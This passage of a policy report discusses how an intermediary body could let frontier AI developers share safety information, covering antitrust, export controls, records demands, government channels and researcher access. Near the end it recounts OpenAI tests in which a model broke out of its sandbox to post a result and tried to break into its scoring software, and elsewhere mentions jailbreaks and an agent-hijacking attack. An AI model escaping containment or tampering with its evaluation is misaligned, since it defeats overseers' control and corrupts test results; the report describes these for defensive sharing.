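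The Congressional Research Service says the Act does not specifically address AI, and CNAS notes that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on it, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said uncertainty about liability was a major reason firms hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. The House's defence bill would add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But defining AI would not by itself make a capability finding an indicator under the Act, so a developer who wants such findings protected should ask for them to be covered explicitly.

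### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down together for safety. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

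Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The two requests deserve separate answers, because a waiver for conversations might do little more than confirm that the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is legal, while an exemption for a slowdown would let competitors agree to limit output, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

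Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that rules could keep newcomers out while the exemption let established firms stop competing with one another. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, seldom agrees with him, but she also rejected special treatment and said that existing law deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

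Kanter is probably right about a jailbreak report. His answer is less useful to a company lawyer who has to decide the same day whether an engineer may describe an unreleased model to a rival. Wrongly approving the conversation could put the company in court for years, while refusing it does no visible harm.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, was more accommodating. He thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, but he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement. Mondaq reports that his department was considering updated guidance. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks developers have more room than the argument over a waiver suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes. In views the Chamber of Commerce published on 17 November, most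 of its experts opposed an exemption and many wanted guidance. In early December there was still no public sign of new guidance.

Private plaintiffs acted before the agencies. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of everyone who pays for the companies' AI services. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Nor do they object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026,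 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and agreeing in public that something is a good idea is very different from promising to do it. The July statement also looks like weak evidence, because it asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects such appeals. But the suit can be expensive even if it fails, and it can make lawyers nervous about information sharing even if it concerns something else. An intermediary body would be wise to keep the pace of development off its agenda entirely, even if its members' chief executives discuss it on social media.

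The White House Accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with six technology companies, has a clause on regular meetings between the companies. The clause is useful evidence that the government wants them to talk, and it makes a federal prosecution for merely meeting very unlikely, but it gives them no immunity. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that officials had known and approved. The Court held that such approval would not protect them, because only Congress could grant immunity. Companies that meet under the Accord therefore still need an agenda and a lawyer in the room. The government's ANCHOR-CI councils for critical infrastructure similarly lack legal protection.

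### Whom each kind of protection binds

The practical difference between an exemption, a safe harbour and guidance is who can still sue, though politicians and executives often use the terms interchangeably.

| Protection | Who grants it | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Courts, federal agencies and private plaintiffs, and states if Congress overrides their laws | It may expire, or cover conduct that harms customers |
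| Safe harbour | Congress | The same, but only for firms that meet its conditions | Firms just outside the conditions get nothing |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Nobody in the strict sense; the department says whether it now intends to challenge a particular plan | The FTC, states and customers can still sue |
| Guidance | Justice Department, FTC or both | Nobody, though courts may find it persuasive | The agencies can withdraw it |

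The Live Nation case illustrates the last two rows. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the ticket seller in 2026, but a group of states carried on, and in April a jury found that the company had broken the law. Similarly, California's attorney general could still sue a developer that had a favorable letter from federal authorities.

A business review letter is nonetheless the most useful thing a new body can get without waiting for Congress. The founders describe their plan to the Justice Department, which asks questions and then publishes its view. In 2014 the department sent such a letter to CyberPoint, a security company, saying it did not intend to object to the company's planned platform for firms to share reports of attacks anonymously. An intermediary body for frontier AI would do much the same with jailbreaks.

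The department considers only plans that firms have not yet carried out, so a new body should apply before its first exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's members have been sharing since 2025, but the Forum could still ask about a new plan, such as its proposed pilot with non-members. One of the Chamber's experts wanted the agencies to answer such requests promptly.

Founders could also use a law that Congress passed for joint research in 1984 and later widened. Joint research under this law can include exchanging research information. Competitors who notify both antitrust agencies of their venture pay ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. Courts must also consider the venture's benefits before ruling it illegal. Filing the notice costs little, and the limit on damages applies to private lawsuits, whereas a letter does not bind private plaintiffs. The law would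 not cover exchanges about prices or marketing, and a court might decide that some threat alerts were not research.

### Sorting what members want to send

Staff who must handle reports quickly need a list they can apply without calling a lawyer each time. The list below is a reasonable starting point under American law, though a body should have its own lawyers check it.

| Item | May members share it? | Conditions |
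|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak report | Yes | Leave out dangerous output and anything about prices or plans |
| An attacker's account pattern | With conditions | Remove personal data and customer names; each firm decides for itself which accounts to close |
| A dangerous-capability result | With conditions | Leave out training methods, costs and launch plans; check export control first |
| A release date | No, until the firm has announced it publicly | None that would make a private exchange safe |
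| An agreed slowdown | No | Each firm may slow down alone or ask the government for a rule |

Sharing account patterns carries a legal risk that engineers may miss. If one developer reports that a customer is copying its model and the other five close the customer's accounts the same afternoon, the customer may claim that the developers organised a boycott. The claim is much weaker if each firm checked its own records and can show why it acted. It also helps if one of them checked and kept the customer.

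Capability results are the hardest items to sort. A developer may have a good reason to warn others that its unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but the warning also reveals that a strong model is coming. The developer could wait until the model is public, when the information has lost most of its commercial value, but by then competitors may have released equally dangerous models. It would be better for the body's staff to circulate the test without the result. Each firm can then run the test on its own models and learn whether it has the same problem, while the staff keep the scores. Firms will still guess that one of them had a reason to write the test, but they won't know which one or when it plans to launch.

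A developer that has postponed a launch to fix a flaw can describe the flaw without mentioning the release date, even if the date seems relevant to safety. If it thinks all developers should delay their launches, it can tell the government, which is allowed to ask them to.

The usual precautions for meetings are a written agenda and a lawyer with the authority to stop the conversation. It also helps if firms send the engineers who repair models and keep away people who set prices or plan launches, because a security engineer who doesn't know the launch date can't reveal it.

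### Europe

The European Union's rule is similar to the American one. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A single exchange of commercially sensitive information can break the rule, even if it goes through a third party. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover such exchanges in detail.

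Article 101 allows a restriction that brings benefits if consumers receive a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. Firms normally have to judge for themselves whether a restriction qualifies. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but it may decline to answer. European cybersecurity law encourages firms to exchange threat information but doesn't exempt them from competition rules, so the sorting table should work under EU law with few changes. European data protection law would be stricter about account patterns, since a network address can count as personal data.

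The EU would probably be as suspicious of a slowdown as Washington. The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* summarizes the official view, which is nearly the opposite of the developers' argument.

### When a recipient is foreign

Export controls can forbid an exchange that antitrust law permits. Google DeepMind, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, has its headquarters in London, so an American firm that sends controlled technology to DeepMind's engineers there is exporting it. Sending the technology to a foreign engineer in California can also require a licence, because US law treats that as an export too (a "deemed export").

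The American rule treats the release as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, but does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. Japan's rules also depend on who has influence over the recipient. They can cover a person living in Tokyo who is employed by a foreign government or company, or who receives substantial sums or instructions from a foreign government. A body with members in both countries therefore cannot simply use one country's list of approved recipients in the other.

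Most jailbreak reports, such as one describing a song that persuades a homework assistant to give away answers, contain nothing that requires a licence. But if a report includes the model's full instructions for producing a listed pathogen or nerve agent, those instructions may be controlled even though the jailbreak is not. Removing them solves the legal problem and also reduces the information hazard.

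American rules also control some technology for building hacking tools, with exceptions for telling people about a vulnerability so that they can fix it and for exchanging information needed to respond to an incident. These exceptions easily cover a report to the engineer who will repair the model, but they may not cover a member that stores working attacks to train its next model, even if the body lists that as a permitted use.

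Export controls generally don't apply to public information, but the most sensitive items, marked TLP:RED, are not meant to be published. Keeping them from attackers therefore also removes the easiest legal justification for sending them abroad. Meserole's request to Congress for clearer export guidance seems justified for this reason, whether or not his request on antitrust is.

The staff could ask each member to name engineers who may receive controlled items, and could check anything about weapons or hacking tools before it goes out. They should not ask members to hire only citizens for these jobs, because American law restricts discrimination by citizenship. Limiting who receives the few controlled items is easier than limiting who works on safety.

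### When someone demands the records

A promise of confidentiality between members does not bind a court or an investigator. An agency can require a firm to hand over its own records, including messages it has exchanged with competitors, as the FTC's demands to AI developers in October 2026 illustrate. Those demands came while developers were hoping the same agency would reassure them about antitrust.

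The 2015 Act helps less here than its list of protections suggests. It restricts what officials may do with threat information that a firm has given the government under the Act, but it does not give the firm a general right to refuse when the FTC asks for documents in the firm's files. The FTC must keep most material it obtains this way confidential and does not have to release it under public-records law, but the agency can't withhold the material from Congress.

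Lawsuits could also expose the Frontier Model Forum's records. The subscribers' suit names the four companies and not the Forum, but plaintiffs can demand documents from an organisation they have not sued. If the case goes far enough, the subscribers may well ask for the Forum's minutes to see whether anyone discussed slowing down. A judge can limit who sees the minutes, and they would help the defendants if they record only discussion of jailbreaks.

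Members can prepare for legal demands by writing every report as if a hostile lawyer will read it, and by leaving out guesses about who was careless. The agreement should require a member that receives a demand to tell the others promptly, where the law allows, and to ask for confidential treatment. Staff should also keep fewer records and delete them on schedule, because a deleted description of an unrepaired jailbreak cannot leak through a court case.

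However, deletion has to stop once the body or a member expects a lawsuit in which the records might matter, because destroying evidence is itself an offence and usually makes whoever did it look guilty. A body that normally deletes network addresses after a few weeks needs a way to suspend deletion for some records and block everyday access to them. Some of the Forum's members have probably had to think about this since September.

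Only Congress could provide much stronger protection, and it has done so for hospitals. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can report medical errors to an independent patient safety organisation, and patients' lawyers generally can't obtain the reports, though they can still get the medical records and question the staff. A similar privilege for frontier AI would cover the analysis that a developer sends to an intermediary body and leave its ordinary logs open to investigators. This would be a more modest request than an antitrust exemption and would do more to encourage candour. As with the hospital law, the privilege shouldn't excuse a developer from reports that other laws require, so that it can't hide an incident from a regulator by sharing it with competitors first.

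## Connecting the body to government and universities

The main reason to connect an intermediary body to government is that developers and intelligence agencies may each hold information the other needs to judge a danger well. For example, a developer may notice that a customer keeps asking its model about the pumps in a city's water system, while an intelligence agency may know that the customer works for a foreign military. Sharing this information is difficult because the government also employs people who can investigate, sue or regulate a firm that reports such a customer.

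CISTEC takes its members' requests to one ministry, which it has dealt with since 1989. An American body for frontier AI would have to deal with at least six parts of the government, and their names, leaders and duties have kept changing since 2025.

### Three ways to make the connection

A developer can sign an agreement directly with the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, under an earlier name in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for publishing the test results. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release, according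 to a Guardian report that Meserole cited to Congress.

Direct agreements can work quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's engineers had thought an attacker could not use them, but CAISI's staff combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. However, an agreement between CAISI and OpenAI does not by itself ensure that Google or Anthropic, whose agents may have the same problem, learn of such a finding.

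A private body can instead keep officials outside and pass selected information to them. The closest example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), where officials are not party to the sharing agreement and learn only what the firms or the FMF's staff choose to tell them. A new body could make this reporting more dependable by appointing a liaison officer who must report certain findings to named officials, usually without identifying the firm that supplied the information.

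Third, the government can convene a center and invite firms to join, as it proposed to do with an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC). The table compares the three approaches. The last column is partly a guess because the center has not opened.

| | One developer and CAISI | Private body with a liaison officer | Center convened by government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for that developer; others may never hear | Fast between members; officials hear later | Slow to set up; then depends on its staff |
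| Candour | Good on technical flaws, if the results stay with the testers | Probably the best, because no official is present | Weaker if regulators attend or can read the reports |
| Coverage | Only developers that sign | Only members, unless outsiders can take part | Potentially all developers and the operators of infrastructure |
| Independence | From industry, but not from politicians | From politicians, but not from the firms that pay | Depends on who appoints the director and pays the staff |

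A founder can choose more than one. American developers already use the first two together, and according to public reports the two cover seven developers in total. xAI has an agreement with CAISI but is not a member of the FMF. Amazon and Meta are FMF members but were not among the firms reported to have signed with CAISI.

CAISI's position has become less stable. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The director it hired in April was gone within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research.

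Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Neither group could point to a finding that the White House had changed. Developers also have reason to worry that technical information they give to testers could reach people who decide on their government contracts or favour a competitor.

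### Britain's institute

Britain also relies on direct agreements, but with a stronger public partner. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's budget is about eight times the American center's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. It tests models that developers give it voluntarily, and it cannot fine a developer or block a release.

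The institute also publishes some of its results. In April 2026 it released an evaluation of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks, and Meserole cited it to a House subcommittee five weeks later. An American industry body was thus using a British government test to inform Congress. Soon afterwards, Congress began asking why the US government's own testers were no longer saying much publicly.

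The British institute is not independent of ministers and is more a testing laboratory than an exchange between developers. Its experience suggests that developers will cooperate with officials who have technical skill and no power to punish. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so a founder should settle early, and tell firms, whether what they share with one government will reach the other.

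### From the AI-ISAC to Gold Eagle

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up the AI-ISAC. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would probably let AI companies exchange warnings and brief the government on what they found. Agencies could then alert hospitals, banks and other operators.

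Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said on 3 February 2026 that the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He could not give a launch date. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, and worried that the industry would later build its own center if they designed theirs badly. In early December there was still no public sign that the government's center had opened. A separate private group launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, but its activities are not evidence that the government's center exists.

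The government then focused on a narrower project. An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury and three other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. About six weeks later, the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, whom the government did not name.

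Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. Suppose four developers' models find the same flaw in a common web server in one week. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the server receive four reports, perhaps among hundreds of trivial ones. Gold Eagle's staff are supposed to confirm that the flaw is real, merge the reports, decide how urgent the repair is and send the details to whoever can make it. They do this through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

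This is useful work, but developers have little to lose by reporting a security flaw in somebody else's software. Even heavy use of Gold Eagle would be little evidence of whether they would report a failure of their own models. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports, but not how many. Its funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury made no specific request for it in the 2027 budget.

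The same order created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government an advanced model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The government finished the terms in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An intermediary body needs to know what officials may do with the information they receive before it can advise its members on the scheme, so it should ask for at least that part of the terms.

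### ANCHOR-CI and the task force

In the summer of 2026, CISA also set up ANCHOR-CI, a system of advisory councils that replaced one the Department of Homeland Security had dismantled 15 months earlier. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists four kinds of council. Some represent established sectors such as energy, some cover threats that several sectors share, and some are regional. The fourth kind is for industries that do not fit the usual sectors, and would suit frontier developers well.

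The councils can discuss threats and advise the department for an initial two years. But companies that attend have lost the liability protection they valued most in the old system, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on this protection to talk candidly about weaknesses. Firms can still use the 2015 Act where it applies, but a broad discussion of strategy may not count as sharing a threat indicator. ANCHOR-CI is therefore better suited to agreeing on who will call whom in an emergency than to discussing unrepaired flaws.

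In October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA, the agency that knows the operators best, has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and that experts said this could hamper the task force. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees. Those meetings may improve the companies' internal controls, but they are not a channel for urgent warnings.

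| Channel | What it carries | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Models for testing, and results for their developers | In place, but CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing |
| The FMF's exchange | Weaknesses, threats and capabilities, among six firms | Operating |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws that AI models have found | Open since July; no public figures |
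| The 30-day access scheme | Unreleased models | Agreed in August; terms still secret in September |
| ANCHOR-CI | Advice and discussion about infrastructure | Set up for two years, without the old legal protection |
| The government's AI-ISAC | Warnings about threats to and from AI | No sign of a launch |

### Whether AI needs its own center

Meserole prefers existing channels partly because he thinks building on them would be faster. IT-ISAC points out that the government can already send intelligence about AI threats to the existing centers, which have procedures for handling sensitive material and sending findings back. Both IT-ISAC and the FMF have an interest in avoiding a new competitor, but the lack of an AI-ISAC after more than 16 months is fair evidence for their view.

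The best argument for a dedicated center is that many industries now depend on a few models. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes a report in which the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that one successful attack on an AI developer could cause problems across several industries at once. The FMF can warn six developers about such an attack, and the hospitals' ISAC can warn hospitals, but neither is responsible for warning everyone who uses the compromised model.

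A center could also give developers a single contact for urgent warnings. Today a firm might reasonably try CAISI, CISA, the NSA, the FBI, the Treasury or the White House, and then spend hours learning which is in charge. Smaller developers outside the FMF need a single contact even more, because they are less likely to know the right official. The government announced Gold Eagle about six weeks after the order, which suggests that new institutions need not be slow.

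The harder problem is who would run it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to recognise AI as a critical infrastructure sector led by CISA, which already leads eight others. But the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who once coordinated cyber policy at the White House, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on the subject. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* describes a bill that would give CISA a dedicated AI team, but would allow up to a year after becoming law to set it up.

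Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over which of them leads. He told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI already lets CISA call quick meetings on new threats and add individual companies to existing sectors. Using this arrangement would avoid the wait for a new sector, but it would not assign anyone to take calls at night.

A small coordination desk seems more promising than a full AI-ISAC. It could receive urgent warnings from any developer and pass a sanitised version to the FMF, the existing ISACs and the relevant government agencies. It would not need its own membership or library of jailbreaks. A non-profit could run it under a government contract, and if an agency later lost interest, the firms would still have one another's contact details.

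### What the government has to send back

Officials, like members' engineers, should reply to each report they receive, and also tell the sender what to do next. CISA took a step in this direction in January 2025 with a playbook on AI security incidents. According to CISA's summary, it covers how firms can share information voluntarily, which protections apply and what the agency will do after it receives a report.

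Developers also need facts that they cannot find themselves. In the water example, once a developer had a lawful basis, it could send the agency the customer's network address and a general description of the questions. The agency might reply that the address belongs to a known foreign group and add five more addresses, and it would not have to reveal how it knew. The developer could then search its own records for these addresses and share them through the intermediary body so that other developers could do the same.

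When the supporting intelligence is classified, the agency can write a short unclassified version first and show the rest to a few engineers with security clearances. A classified briefing for chief executives is a poor substitute, because the engineer who has to block the accounts may not be allowed to be told what was said.

Government warnings to the public are now quite specific. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026), the FBI named an automated hacking tool called ARTEX on 13 November, and CISA named several similar tools on 1 December. In some attacks, intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours. But criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. The FBI may have discovered this late or warned some firms privately, so the delay does not prove that it withheld the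 information. An intermediary body could record when its members first saw such a tool and when the government first told them about it.

Agencies should also return test results to the firms that supply the models. The June order allows agencies to share their secret assessments of models with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets officials share nothing. A firm that hands over an unreleased model should get a written promise that it will receive the results in time to fix the model before release.

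### Writing the firewall

Aviation has a well-tested way to separate reporting from punishment. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, began inviting pilots to report dangerous mistakes. It soon concluded that pilots would be more candid with another organization, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before the regulator sees the reports. The regulator's rules bar it from using them against pilots, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

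An agreement between an intermediary body and an agency could copy this with a few provisions.

1. Named officials receive the reports. None of them works on enforcement, government contracts or licences, and they may not reveal the sender to anyone else in government, including the White House, without the sender's consent.
2. Officials may use a report to prevent harm or repair a weakness. They may not use it as evidence to punish the sender for the failure it describes.
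3. The officials may break confidentiality to prevent imminent serious harm or report a serious crime, and they tell the sender when they do.
4. Enforcers may still investigate the same event with evidence they get elsewhere, and any legal duty to report it remains.
5. The agency treats reports as confidential business information and warns the body before it releases any under public-records law.
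6. An outside auditor checks every year who opened the reports. If the agency has broken the agreement, the body can stop sending them.

The fifth provision addresses a request from Meserole, who wants the government to explain when the public could obtain information that firms give it voluntarily. The first provision matters more now that CAISI's officials may be reporting to the White House, because a promise that covers only one agency's enforcement staff gives firms little protection if the information can move to another office.

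The third is the hardest to draft. Firms would like a guarantee that reporting a dangerous model will not lead the government to stop it, but that would promise too much, because officials who learn that a model could cause a disaster have to be able to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. The firewall should protect a firm from punishment for an honest report but leave the government free to deal with the danger.

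An agency can withdraw from such an agreement, and the agreement cannot bind the states. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in late 2026 over 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, that the state's attorney general says showed a loss of control. A federal firewall would not have prevented that suit. The simplest protection is therefore to withhold the sender's name from officials unless they need it, because they can't pass on a name they don't have.

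### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would make part of this voluntary system a legal duty. The largest developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

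The FMF's exchange could continue alongside these duties, but CAISI's position would be more awkward because it belongs to the Commerce Department. A developer that volunteered a worrying test result to CAISI would be telling the department that could halt its work. If the bill passes, CAISI will need a firewall between itself and the officials in the department who could order a halt.

The bill's sponsors also want to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. That could mean fewer offices receive reports, but it would also remove some of the state oversight that makes developers take a voluntary body seriously.

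A rival House bill would change CAISI's role more directly. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. In most cases, developers would have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. CAISI could still test models, but developers would have less reason to spend time on a second, voluntary review.

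Neither bill should affect a founder's plans for the next few months. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Both parties support rules for frontier developers, but Democrats will hold majorities in the new Congress while the president is a Republican, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

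### Letting researchers in

Universities and independent evaluators often need restricted information to find a model's weaknesses. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press, for example, that a test checking only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. To find the mistake, a researcher needs the full record of what the agent did, and that record may contain customers' details or a working attack.

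The body should therefore vet researchers for access to particular material, as IBBIS does for dangerous biological data, and publish its criteria. The June order lets the government and developers choose "trusted partners" for early access to models but does not say who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards based on what each partner would do with the model. When vetting a researcher, the body might ask what the work is for, who else has access to the laboratory's systems and whether a competitor is funding the project.

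An academic who signs away the right to publish may have little to show for a year's work, but a developer needs time to repair a flaw before it becomes public. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days, and a body could use the same period as its default and let its staff grant an extension if repairs prove difficult. The developer could ask the researcher to remove a working attack or a trade secret, but it should not be able to block the conclusion that its model is unsafe.

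A developer's veto over publication would also make it harder to involve foreign researchers. American export controls generally exempt university research that the researchers are free to publish. A university that accepts a veto can lose this exemption, and may then need a licence before it can show controlled technology to a foreign doctoral student. A temporary review to remove the developer's own secrets usually doesn't affect the exemption. As with members' engineers, the body can restrict the few controlled items to named people. Excluding every foreign researcher would be simpler, but it would turn away a large share of the people who know how to find these flaws.

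Paying for the work is the next problem. In late 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its systems. Depending on the project, they may see unfinished models, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers, which is much better access than outsiders usually get. But ITPro reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The Associated Press notes that developers can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them.

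An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much it matters who chooses the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were far less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that the source of the money alone made the difference.

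An intermediary body could do something similar by collecting a fee from every member and assigning evaluators itself. Testing a frontier model takes rarer skills than measuring smoke, so the body would probably have to choose from a short list instead of drawing lots. It would also have to ensure that no evaluator depended on one developer for most of its income.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as an independent check on the NSA's judgements about models. At present the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centers' contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. They also have secure buildings and cleared staff, which partly answers an objection from Representative Josh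 Gottheimer, the sponsor of the rival bill, who says outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. However, the centers depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use the same models.

An evaluator's contract should allow it to send urgent findings to the intermediary body, whoever pays for the evaluation. For example, METR might find a fault in OpenAI's monitoring that other developers are likely to share, but an ordinary confidentiality clause could stop METR from telling them. The contract could give OpenAI a few days to send the warning itself and, if OpenAI doesn't, let METR send a version without OpenAI's name.

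## Turning shared information into guidance and standards

An alert about one fault helps only the firms that receive it. Other developers benefit if someone turns the alerts into advice they can follow. CISTEC produces this kind of advice through its parameter sheets and model compliance programme, but it works mainly from published law. An intermediary body for frontier AI has to start from reports it has promised to keep confidential.

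### From a secret report to public advice

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show what the work would involve. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. Its instructions included posting a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding flaws in the sandbox, got out and posted the result. In another test, it tried to break into the software scoring it so it could see other models' private answers.

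If OpenAI had reported these incidents in confidence to an intermediary body instead of publishing them, and a second developer had reported something similar, the body's staff would first look for what the reports had in common. The flaws in the two firms' sandboxes would probably differ, and each firm could repair its own. The shared pattern would be that a model treated a security barrier as one more obstacle to finishing its task. Reports from two firms would be better evidence of this pattern than two reports from one firm, whose training methods might explain both.

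The staff would then remove the firms' names, the make of the sandbox and the steps of the escape, but keep the guidance more specific than "monitor agents carefully". The lesson OpenAI drew was to monitor an agent's behaviour over a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. That is about the right level of detail, since another developer can act on it and an attacker learns little from it.

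Engineers who run agents every day should help write the draft, since they know what such monitoring costs and how often it raises false alarms. The firms that sent the reports should check that the draft doesn't identify them. People outside the membership should also read it, since a small developer can say whether it could afford to follow the advice, and an academic may know an easy way around it. The body then publishes the guidance with a date, and revises it when a firm follows the advice and the failure happens anyway.

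### What the Frontier Model Forum has issued

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports. Meserole cited three of them when he testified to Congress in June 2026. A July 2024 brief covers basic security practices. A February 2026 technical report covers cyber risks in frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' policies on which dangerous capabilities they look for and how they will respond. The third, a brief on AI agents, came out the day before his testimony.

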